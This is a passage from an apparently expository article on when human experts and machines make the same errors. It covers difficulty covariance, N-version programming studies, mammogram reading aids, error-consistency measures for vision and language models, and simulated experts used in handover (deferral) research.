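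In the 1,000-case example, expert A and the machine are both wrong on about 28 scans. Multiplying their error rates, 13% for the expert and 7.6% for the machine, gives only 0.99%, or about 10 scans, because it doesn't account for the same 200 scans being hard for both.

### The covariance term

Let the difficulty functions u(x) = 1 − H(x) and v(x) = 1 − M(x) be the person's and the machine's chances of error on case x. Suppose that once we know the case, learning that the machine erred doesn't change the person's chance of error. This assumption, called conditional independence, is plausible if the two work separately. The chance that both err on case x is then u(x) × v(x), and the chance that both err on a random case is the average of that product over all cases.

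The average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages, and the difference is the covariance. So

P(both err) = E[u] × E[v] + Cov(u, v),

where E means the average over cases. The first term is the obvious estimate. The second is the difficulty covariance. It is positive if the cases that are unusually hard for the person tend to be unusually hard for the machine too, and negative if they tend to be easy for it.

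For A and the machine, the sum over the easy and hard scans is

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.0278.

With only two groups of cases, the covariance is the product of the share of easy cases, the share of hard cases, and both parties' increases in error rate from easy to hard. For A and the machine, that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.40 × 0.28, or 1.79 percentage points. Expert B's error rate falls from 15% on easy cases to 5% on hard ones, so B's covariance with the machine is negative.

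| Pair | Both err, if independent | Difficulty covariance | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A and the machine | 0.99% | +1.79 | 2.78% |
| Expert B and the machine | 0.99% | −0.45 | 0.54% |
| Two experts like A | 1.69% | +2.56 | 4.25% |
| Two experts like B | 1.69% | +0.16 | 1.85% |
| Expert A and expert B | 1.69% | −0.64 | 1.05% |

The machine makes 76 errors, 60 of them on hard scans. So if we learn that the machine got a scan wrong, the scan is probably hard, and A's chance of being wrong about it rises from 13% to 37%, while B's falls from 13% to 7%. This happens even though neither expert has seen the machine's answer.

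It also affects how far the hospital can trust an answer that the expert and the machine agree on. If each scan has two possible answers, A and the machine are wrong on 3.3% of the scans they agree on. B and the machine are wrong on 0.7% of theirs, although A and B have the same overall accuracy.

A low rate of shared error is not enough to make handover work, though. A is right on 48 of the 76 scans that the machine gets wrong, so a selector that chose a correct answer whenever either gave one would reach 97.2% accuracy. But the clinic can't tell which 48, and handing A all the hard scans brought accuracy down to 89.4%.

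The covariance is zero if either party's difficulty is the same on every case, even if the other's varies. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, apply this result to the safety systems of nuclear reactors. In the clinic, anyone who uses the single-accuracy model therefore assumes that human and machine errors are independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that the covariance can't be negative if both difficulty functions rise with one common factor. The Rasch model has exactly one such factor, so it rules out a negative covariance.

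### Programs that fail together

The formula comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

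Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this reasoning is unsafe even when the teams really do work separately. They imagined picking programmers at random from a large population. For each input x, some proportion of that population would write a program that fails on it. This proportion is the difficulty function, and it is the same for every version, because every programmer comes from the same population. The covariance of a function with itself is its variance, so

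P(both err) = (E[u])² + Var(u).

A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if difficulty is the same for every input that has a chance of occurring. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect of varying difficulty with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If we pick the condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

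The same result applies to a hospital that sends each scan to whichever two radiologists are free. The two radiologists then share one difficulty function, so their errors will coincide more often than the product of their error rates would suggest, unless every scan is equally hard.

A low error rate is not evidence of independence, because even when errors are rare, shared difficulty can make joint failures much more common than independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. A single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. From their figures, two programs would fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 150 times as often as if their failures were independent. A vote among five programs fails about 100 times less often than one program does, but if failures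 were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often.

Adding voters can even make the result worse, as with the traps that mislead most readers. Another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples mixes ordinary inputs with some that more than half of the population of versions fail on. In that example, seven versions do better than any larger number.

The best-known test of independence with real programs is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

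Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but has to remember that both 0 and 180 degrees indicate a line. More than one student forgot one of these two angles. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, their answers were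 "surprisingly similar".

Another explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that testing had already removed the more unusual faults and left the common ones. The same could happen with people. If training and exams correct doctors' individual mistakes more effectively than the mistakes everyone makes, the errors that remain among qualified doctors will be mostly shared.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used the same specification and admitted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 121 of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same tests. Many programs found the circle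 passing through three points, but the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor version, which the other two programs in a group could outvote. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, and those that did averaged about 415 failures each. Voting removed the errors that only one program made, but almost none of the errors that programs shared.

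Eckhardt and Lee's result is pessimistic because it assumes that everyone finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), the source of the general formula above. In their model, two teams use different methods, so each team has its own difficulty function, and the extra term becomes a covariance instead of a variance. Because a covariance can be negative, two programs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

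Negative covariance seems to be rare in software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in a second experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs. The review calls the second case "rather a contrived one".

A less extreme difference can still help. In the table above, pairing A with B leaves fewer shared errors than pairing two experts like A or two like B. But Littlewood and colleagues warn against choosing a partner only because they are different, since a partner who is bad enough overall will add shared errors even if their weaknesses are unusual.

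People and machines learn so differently that we might hope their difficulty functions differ too, but only measurements of real human and machine errors can show whether they do. Before taking those measurements, a designer can still work out the worst case. Bishop and colleagues do this for a reactor with two safety channels, where engineers know how often one channel fails on each type of demand but know only the average failure rate of the other. They assign as many of the second channel's failures as possible to the type of demand on which the first fails most often, then to the next worst type, and so on.

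In the clinic, the worst case is that all 130 of an expert's errors fall on the hard scans. The expert and the machine would then both be wrong on 3.9% of all scans, compared with 0.26% if all 130 fell on the easy ones.

### A computer aid for reading mammograms

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, apply the same mathematics to a person working with a machine. Their example is breast cancer screening, where a program marks suspicious features on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. They consider only patients who have cancer, so the only possible error is failing to recall a patient.

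In the parallel version of the model, the reader examines the films alone and only then looks at the program's marks. A relevant feature goes unnoticed only if both the reader and the program miss it. The chance of this is the product of their average miss rates, plus the covariance. The reader must then judge the feature correctly without help from the program, which only points features out.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that this version described real practice. Readers may not separate noticing a feature from judging it, so researchers would struggle to measure the two steps. Readers may also look at the marks first, whatever their instructions. And a reader might take a feature more or less seriously because the program had marked it.

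The sequential version avoids these assumptions. It takes the reader's error rate when the program has marked the cancer and the error rate when it has missed it, and weights them by how often each happens. For each class of patient x,

P(reader errs) = P(errs | program succeeds) + P(program misses) × t(x),

where t(x) is the reader's error rate when the program misses minus the error rate when it succeeds. If t(x) is 0, the reader errs equally often either way. If it is 1, the reader is right exactly when the program is.

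The worked example has two classes of patient. The "trial" is an experiment with a high proportion of difficult cases, and the "field" is everyday screening. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real product, but Strigini and colleagues chose them to be realistic in size.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
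| Program misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader errs if the program misses | 18% | 90% |
| Reader errs if the program succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader errs overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Weighting the bottom row by the share of each class gives a failure probability of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. The difference comes only from the mix of patients, as neither the reader nor the program is any better in the field.

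Suppose engineers can cut the program's miss rate to a tenth of its present level, but only for one of the two classes. In the field, the program misses 6.3 easy cases and 4.1 difficult ones per 100 cancers, because easy cases are much more common. Improving the program on easy cases would therefore remove more of its misses, but would reduce the failure probability in the field only from 0.189 to 0.187. The same improvement on difficult cases would reduce it to 0.171, a reduction about eight times as large.

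The explanation is t(x). On easy cases, the reader does nearly as well without the program's help, so most of the misses the program avoids there would have done no harm. On difficult cases, the reader depends heavily on the program. Even a program that never missed anything would bring the field figure down only to 0.166, because readers sometimes fail to recall a patient whose cancer the program has marked.

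When we average over both classes, a covariance appears again, this time between the program's miss rate and t(x). In the field, this covariance adds 1.4 percentage points to the failure probability, while the product of the average miss rate and the average t(x) adds only 0.9. An engineer who used only the averages would therefore overlook more than half of what the program's misses add to the failure probability.

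The forecast assumes that the reader's behaviour stays the same, but readers might pay less attention if the program became more reliable. Strigini and colleagues thought a reader might not notice the improvement, since fewer than 1% of screened patients have cancer and the program misses few of those. A 2013 reanalysis examined how prompts affected the decisions of real mammogram readers.

### When conditional independence fails

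The covariance formula assumes that errors are independent once we know the case, while the class-conditional model makes the stronger assumption that they are independent once we know only the true answer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, treat the stronger assumption as standard in research on human-AI decisions. They describe it as an idealised setting in which neither party sees the other's output, and accept that many real deployments may not satisfy it.

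But keeping A and the machine from seeing each other's answers is not enough to make the stronger assumption true. In the earlier version of the clinic, where the true answer has no bearing on difficulty, they both err on 2.78% of the diseased scans, not the 0.99% that assumption implies. Working separately can make their errors independent for a given scan, but the diseased scans still vary in difficulty.

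*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) uses the stronger assumption more cautiously, applying it to easy cases, where people's mistakes are rare and look like random slips. This is more defensible because uniformly easy cases vary little in difficulty, so there is little shared variation to make people's errors coincide. It doesn't help with the hard cases, which a handover system sends to people.

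Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine diagnostic tests. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, notes that blood in the urine can have other causes. Two tests that both react to blood can therefore give a false positive for the same uninfected patient. The simulations in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* show that ignoring such links biases estimates of the tests' accuracy, and that stronger links cause more bias. Some estimates were biased even for tests that weren't linked, and common statistical checks often failed to detect the problem. The same bias could affect any method that estimates experts' accuracy without an answer key, such as Dawid and Skene's.

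The weaker assumption can fail too, most obviously when the person sees the machine's answer first. Suppose A starts looking at the machine's output before reading the hard scans, and then misreads 70% of the hard scans the machine gets wrong and about 34% of those it gets right. A's error rate on hard scans is still 45%, so a hospital that tracked only A's accuracy would notice no change. But the share of all scans that both A and the machine get wrong rises from 2.8% to 4.3%.

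People can also come to share errors through their training. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI help affected the diagnosis of lung cancer from CT scans, in two experiments with 576 medical novices. Help during training made the novices more accurate, but they had more errors in common than novices who got help only during the task. Shared training changes which scans people find hard, which affects the covariance. It doesn't break conditional independence, since two people with the same training can still read a scan separately.

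A more common problem is that nobody can measure the difficulty of each scan, so researchers sort cases into classes and treat every case in a class as equally hard. Suppose the clinic's 200 hard scans are really two groups of 100. In the first group, the machine is wrong on 50% and A on 80%. In the second, each is wrong on 10%. Across all 200, the averages are still 30% for the machine and 45% for A, but both err on 41 of the hard scans, not the 27 expected from those averages. The total for all 1,000 scans rises from 28 to about 42. If A's two error rates were swapped, the total would be about 14.

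The same hidden variation can distort t(x). In the first version of this example, A is wrong on 68% of the hard scans that the machine gets wrong, and on 35% of those it gets right. The resulting t(x) of 0.33 makes A seem to depend on the machine, even though A has never seen its output. Strigini and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that "coherence index" might be a better name for t(x), since it measures how closely the reader's errors follow the program's without explaining why. They also advise improving the program on difficult cases, but if the 0.50 in their example came only from a mixture of harder and easier patients, doing so would not help the reader.

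Hidden variation also raises the worst-case shared error rate. The 3.9% figure assumes that the machine has a 30% chance of error on every hard scan. But a program normally gives the same answer each time it reads the same scan, so its chance of error on any one scan is 0 or 1. An expert who makes 130 errors could be wrong on all 76 scans the machine gets wrong, which would make the shared error rate 7.6%.

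A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by having both parties read the same sample of scans and counting the shared errors directly. However, the count applies only to that mix of cases and that way of working, and it depends on the ground truth. If the panel that set the correct answers was wrong about 10 of the 1,000 scans, and A and the machine were both right about them, the hospital would record 10 shared errors that neither had made. This is the total number the pair would be expected to share if their errors were independent.

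## Whether people and machines find the same cases hard

Researchers have tested people and machines on the same blurred photographs, exam questions and word puzzles. On many tasks, people do worse than usual on the cases the machine gets wrong, as expert A does. On a few, people and machines have nearly opposite weaknesses, as expert B and the machine do.

We can't tell which pattern we have by counting how often a person and a machine agree, because two accurate parties agree most of the time. In the 1,000-case example, expert A and the machine are either both right or both wrong on about 850 scans, and expert B and the machine on 805. If expert A's errors were independent of the machine's, the two would still agree on 814.

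### Error consistency

To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure they call error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two raters, to whether each party was right or wrong on each case:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two parties who give different wrong answers count as agreeing, since both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often the two would agree if their errors were independent, which is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates. κ is 1 if the two are right and wrong on exactly the same cases, 0 if they agree as often as expected, and negative if they agree less often. Between the machine and each expert, κ is about 0.19 for expert A and about −0.05 for expert B.

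The numerator turns out to be twice the difficulty covariance. If errors are conditionally independent, the chance that the two agree on case x is

u(x)v(x) + (1 − u(x))(1 − v(x)) = 1 − u(x) − v(x) + 2u(x)v(x).

Observed agreement is the average of this over all cases. Expected agreement has the same form, with the average error rates in place of u(x) and v(x). When we subtract one from the other, everything cancels except 2(E[uv] − E[u]E[v]), so

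κ = 2 Cov(u, v) / (1 − expected agreement).

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) derives the same identity from test data, using the share of people who recognised each image. If one party has seen the other's answers, the numerator becomes twice the covariance of the errors themselves, which includes the effects of both shared difficulty and copying.

κ is easy to misread in two ways. Two experts exactly like A, with identical difficulty functions, have a κ of only 0.23, because chance still decides which of the hard scans each of them gets wrong. So a sensible yardstick for a person and a machine is the κ between two people, not 1.

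The other problem is that the two accuracies limit how high or low κ can go. For an expert at 87% and a machine at 92.4%, κ must lie between −0.11 and 0.71. Suppose a better machine gets only 5 of the 1,000 scans wrong, and the expert gets those 5 wrong too. The expert can't correct any of the machine's errors, yet κ is only about 0.07, because the expert also makes 125 errors that the machine doesn't. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions a proposal to rescale κ between its limits for this reason. For handover, a more useful measure is how often people are right on the cases the machine gets wrong.

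### From early image networks to current vision models

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among sixteen categories, such as car, dog or chair. In the largest test, each of ten people judged 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.33. It was only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, and 0.08 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. κ was much higher between networks, reaching 0.79 for one pair.

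These results probably exaggerate how much the networks differ from people on ordinary pictures, because the test deliberately used pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. Earlier work had found that such networks rely heavily on texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. The networks were also less accurate than the people, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low figures at least partly to that gap. On plain black silhouettes, which have no texture, Geirhos and colleagues found that better networks did make more human-like errors.

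Later models agree more closely with people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for models trained on very large collections of web images. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including commercial ones from 2025 and 2026, on 80 of the silhouettes and compared them with the recorded answers of ten people. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Only four of the 34 reached 0.49, the average κ between two people, but the other 30 typically scored about 0.38, or 78% of that average. Pairs of people varied from 0.15 to 0.81. With so few images and people, the ranking of individual models is weak evidence of real differences between them.

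How long people look also matters. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 153 participants answered questions about pictures, drawn from 960 questions in ten existing test collections. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either beforehand or only afterwards. People were right 67% of the time after a glimpse, and 81% when they had read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. On one question, all five people who had the easier conditions were right, but only one of the six who had a glimpse was.

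Kang and colleagues also gave the questions to 20 models. The highest κ between a model and the majority answer of a group of people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others when people could take their time. Simple models that process the picture and the question separately tended to share errors with people who had only glimpsed the picture, though no more than expected from their low accuracy. Most of the stronger models, which process the two together, shared more errors with people who had looked for longer. So a hospital that measured how often a model and its radiologists make the same errors could get a different result if the radiologists were rushed than if they had time.

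### How different a partner has to be

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a team gains when people and machines find different cases hard. They took 1,200 photographs of sixteen kinds of object and distorted each at four levels of noise, which gave 4,800 images. They collected about 29,000 labels from 145 people, who rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. Five image networks labelled the same images after varying amounts of training on noisy pictures.

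Some images were hard only for people or only for networks. Steyvers and colleagues show several images that at least four of the five networks recognised but at most one of the six people did. They also show others that all six people recognised but at most one network did.

In the statistical model, the person and the network each give every possible label a hidden score, and usually choose the label with the highest one. The true label gets a higher score on average, but the scores also vary from image to image. The person and the network share some of this variation, and the correlation ρ measures how much. The network's scores can be read from its output probabilities, but the person's have to be inferred from their chosen label and stated confidence.

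On the least noisy images, ρ was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These figures describe scores, not errors, so we can't compare them directly with κ. But they show the same pattern as the earlier tests, in which two people or two networks resembled each other more than a person and a network did.

Steyvers and colleagues set a higher bar for complementarity than beating either party alone. Their mixed pair, a person and a network whose answers a formula merges, has to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Let d be a party's skill, meaning the average gap between its scores for right and wrong labels, divided by the amount of random variation. The accuracy of a pair then depends on a single number, r:

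- two people: r² = 2d_H² / (1 + ρ_HH)
- two networks: r² = 2d_M² / (1 + ρ_MM)
- a person and a network: r² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ_HM d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²)

H stands for the human and M for the machine, and the pair with the largest r is the most accurate. If the human and the machine are equally skilled, the last formula reduces to 2d²/(1 + ρ_HM). The mixed pair is then the most accurate exactly when ρ_HM, the correlation between human and machine, is lower than both the correlation between two humans and the correlation between two machines.

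A low correlation between a person and a network can offset only a limited difference in skill. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the condition with correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. With those values, the mixed pair does better than either other pair as long as the network has no more than about 1.4 times the person's skill, or the person no more than about 1.3 times the network's. If the person and the network were completely uncorrelated, these limits would rise to about 2.4 and 2.1. The experiments agreed with the theory, since across 320 comparisons mixed pairs did better only where the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy.

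A hospital that only wants to beat its machine has an easier target. In this model, a merged pair is never less accurate than its better member, and the weaker member adds nothing only if its skill is exactly ρ times the other's. But this assumes that the person reads every case and that the formula gives each answer the right weight. In a handover, the person's answer replaces the machine's, so a weak expert can lower accuracy, as expert A does in the clinic.

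### Language models

The image networks in that experiment are now old, and language models do many tasks that have little to do with recognising objects. Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from Dutch word puzzles. In *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, "advocaat" is a lawyer, an egg liqueur and the surname of a football coach. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle and were right 54% of the time. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three solved them, and gives the accuracy of GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) in each group.

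| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Both models did worst on the puzzles that no person solved. From these figures, κ between the model and one person works out to about 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Sol. κ is lower for Sol mainly because Sol makes so few errors, and at its accuracy κ couldn't have exceeded about 0.26. The drop doesn't show that Sol's errors are less like people's, since people solved about 38% of the puzzles that GPT-4.1 missed and only about 29% of those that Sol missed. Sol missed only about 22 puzzles, so the difference between those percentages could be chance. Both are well below people's average accuracy of 54%, so someone who relied on that average would have expected people to correct many more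 of either model's errors.

A larger study found a similar overall pattern with more exceptions. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, used 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app that records the share of players who answer each one correctly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 95% correctly, compared with 42% for the players. These figures are not directly comparable, because players could buzz in before hearing the whole question. Error rates for people and models still tended to rise together, but in half of the settings the models did worst on questions that only 20% to 40% of players got wrong. One of these questions asked for a portable light used in camping, whose name comes from the Greek word for "torch". Two-thirds of players correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

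The link is weaker for exam questions. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, to estimate how hard students would find each of more than 4,000 questions from US medical licensing exams, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admissions test. Real students had already tried these questions. The correlation between the models' estimates and the students' results averaged 0.28, and was only 0.13 for the medical questions.

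They also had the models answer the questions, and fitted a Rasch model to the results, treating the models as students. The resulting order of difficulty matched the students' order even less closely than the models' estimates did. Part of the reason may be that strong models get most exam questions right, which leaves few errors to rank the questions by. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found a similarly poor match on other question sets. Difficulty for models correlated weakly and positively with human measures of difficulty on ARC, a set of science questions, and mostly not at all or negatively on MMLU-Pro, a harder set covering many subjects.

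A newer study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), found that people and models had opposite weaknesses. Four people attempted each of 315 simple tasks, such as counting mugs in a photograph or following a rule for rearranging letters. The researchers later tested 18 recent models on a selection of the tasks. Across 19 types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas.

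The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that models find easy what people find hard. The researchers included only tasks that at least one model had failed, which left out the tasks that models reliably solve. The human and model figures also come from different sets of tasks, because the models' final test excluded any task that fewer than three of the four people had solved. In that final set, models were right on 89% of the tasks that all four people had solved and 93% of those that one person had missed. If people and models found the same tasks hard, the second figure would be lower, but the remaining tasks varied little in how hard people found them.

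*HUME* (2025) also compared whole types of task and found the opposite. Across 19 combinations of task and language, people and language models tended to do well on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.52. The tasks came from tests of text embedding, the conversion of text into numbers that capture its meaning, and the researchers hadn't selected them for being easy for people and hard for models. But a correlation across types of task is weak evidence about single cases, because a person and a model could both find Arabic harder than English and still make mistakes on different sentences in each.

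Models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Li and colleagues found this for estimates of difficulty, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models are the most strongly correlated with each other. A second language model may therefore be a poor check on the first, even where a less accurate person would be a useful one.

### Why difficulty is shared, and why it isn't

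Poor evidence makes a case hard for both people and machines. When Steyvers and colleagues added noise to their photographs, people and networks both became less accurate, because the noise removed information they needed to recognise the object. Rare words are also hard for both, because neither has had much chance to learn them. In the Dutch puzzles, people and models did better the more often the answer appeared in a large collection of news articles, with correlations of 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models.

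Training on human labels can also pass people's mistakes on to machines. If doctors often misread one kind of shadow, a machine trained on their readings will probably misread it too. A later biopsy would reveal the shared error, but a panel of doctors might make the same mistake, and the hospital would then score both the doctor and the machine as right.

People and machines find different cases hard when one has information the other lacks, such as when a doctor can see the patient and the model can't. Models can also have the advantage. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the strong models correctly answered some questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. About three-quarters of these questions came from three of the ten collections, including one that asks about tiny details in large pictures. The participants couldn't zoom in, so many of the details may have been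 too small for them to see. A radiologist who can enlarge the scan might not have this disadvantage.

People and machines may also use different features of the same case. GPT-4o's accuracy on the Japanese quiz was 97% when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87% when it had none, while the players' accuracy barely changed. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies in which AI models marked short written answers, found that agreement between human markers did not predict how well models agreed with them. It attributes disagreement between people to ambiguity and vague marking rules, and the models' failures to causes such as children's unusual spelling. In a clinic, then, a scan that two doctors disagree about will not necessarily be hard for the machine.

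Lapses of attention are mostly a human problem. In one task from *Humanity's First Exam*, people had to list the capital letters in a sentence, and three out of four left out a letter or added one. If lapses happen at random, they add errors to easy and hard cases alike, which raises a person's error rate without adding to the covariance. But if people lose concentration mainly on dull, routine cases that the machine handles well, the covariance can become negative, as it does for Expert B, who is careless with routine scans.

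Studies disagree partly because they measure difficulty differently. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues note in *On the Perception of Difficulty* that researchers often judge how hard a case is for a machine by the machine's confidence, but how hard it is for people by how many of them get it right. In a small sample of the noisy photographs, the team found images that people had labelled with equal accuracy but very different confidence.

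The difficulty covariance also depends on the mix of cases. With several kinds of case, it is the average covariance within each kind plus the covariance between the kinds' average error rates. Suppose half of the clinic's work is scans and half is handwritten referral letters. Expert A misreads 1% of the letters and the machine misreads 20%, and every letter is equally hard. The scans alone have a covariance of 1.79 percentage points. For the combined work, the within-kind part is half of that, or 0.90, and the between-kind part is −0.37, for a total of 0.52. The pair now looks much more complementary, although nothing about the scans has changed. The clinic can easily use this difference by giving A all the letters.

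## How experiments simulate human experts

A handover rule may send any case to any available expert, so researchers can score the rule properly only if they know what each expert would have answered on each case. Such records are rare because in ordinary work, for example, one radiologist reads a scan and nobody learns how the others would have read it. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) knew of only two public collections of real answers suited to training a system that chooses among several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets, and 170 online workers each labelled about 87 of them as offensive or not.

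Many researchers therefore use simulated experts, which are programs that produce "human" answers from an assumed error model. They take cases with known answers and choose how likely the program is to get each one wrong. They then know H(x) exactly, which nobody does for a real doctor. But they have also chosen which cases are hard for the simulated expert, and that choice can determine how much a handover can help.

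### Perfect on some classes, guessing on the rest

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method for training a machine together with the rule that decides when to hand a case to the expert. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert labels every image in the first k classes correctly and picks one of the ten labels at random for any other image. With k = 5 and classes of equal size, the expert is right 55% of the time: 50% from the classes it knows and 5% from correct guesses on the rest.

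How hard an image is for this expert depends only on its true class, so a blurred cat is as easy as a sharp one. The expert is a class-conditional model with an extreme confusion matrix. The rule doesn't depend on the machine, so the classes the expert is good at could be the ones the machine handles best or worst.

The choice of machine also affects how much the expert can add, because a weaker machine leaves more errors for the expert to correct. Mozannar and Sontag used a smaller network and left out a standard training technique, which gave them a machine with 90.47% accuracy where 96.2% was achievable. They disclosed this and explained that they wanted to compare methods on a fixed machine. If the machine were equally accurate on all ten classes and the system always recognised which images belonged to the expert's five, the team would score 95.2% with the weaker machine, a gain of 4.8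 percentage points, and 98.1% with the stronger one, a gain of 1.9 points.

In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who read chest X-rays and was more accurate when the image showed a support device, on the reasoning that the expert may know such a patient's medical history. They varied the expert's accuracy with and without a device and compared several handover methods. When the expert was 70% accurate on every X-ray, a method that estimated the expert's confidence did no better than one that used only the machine's, as the single-accuracy model predicts. It did better when the two accuracies differed, so the benefit of modelling the expert depended on values that the researchers had chosen.

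Another simulated expert uses real human answers. CIFAR-10H has about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each image, and the program draws one at random as the expert's answer. H(x) is then the fraction of that image's labels that are correct, so people's real answers determine how hard each image is. This expert was right 95.2% of the time. The best system reached 96.3%, while a rival that estimated the two confidences separately reached 95.1%, no better than the expert alone. The images are easy for people, so there was little room for a larger gain.

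### Specialists in different regions

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, scattered 1,000 points on a plane in three clusters of nearly equal size. A machine could learn a point's label from its position only in the orange cluster, because coin flips set the labels in the blue and green clusters. One simulated expert was always right about blue points, the other was always right about green points, and each guessed on all other points.

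The machine and the two experts are each right about 67% of the time. If the machine takes the orange points and each expert takes the cluster they know, every answer is right, and the system that Keswani and colleagues trained scored 100%. A rival method that gave each worker a single reliability figure scored 67%. A point's difficulty depends on its cluster, and the design ties human difficulty to the machine's by making each expert perfect on a cluster where the machine can only guess. The difficulty covariance between the machine and either expert is about −2.8 percentage points.

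The same paper has a milder simulation, in which twenty experts judge whether tweets are offensive. Each expert is more accurate on one of two dialects but is right at least 60% of the time on both. The method with one figure per worker scored 96%, compared with 92% for the basic version of the new system and 98% for a version designed to protect the worse-served dialect. The one-figure method had been useless on the clusters, but it came close to the top here because the experts' weaknesses were less severe.

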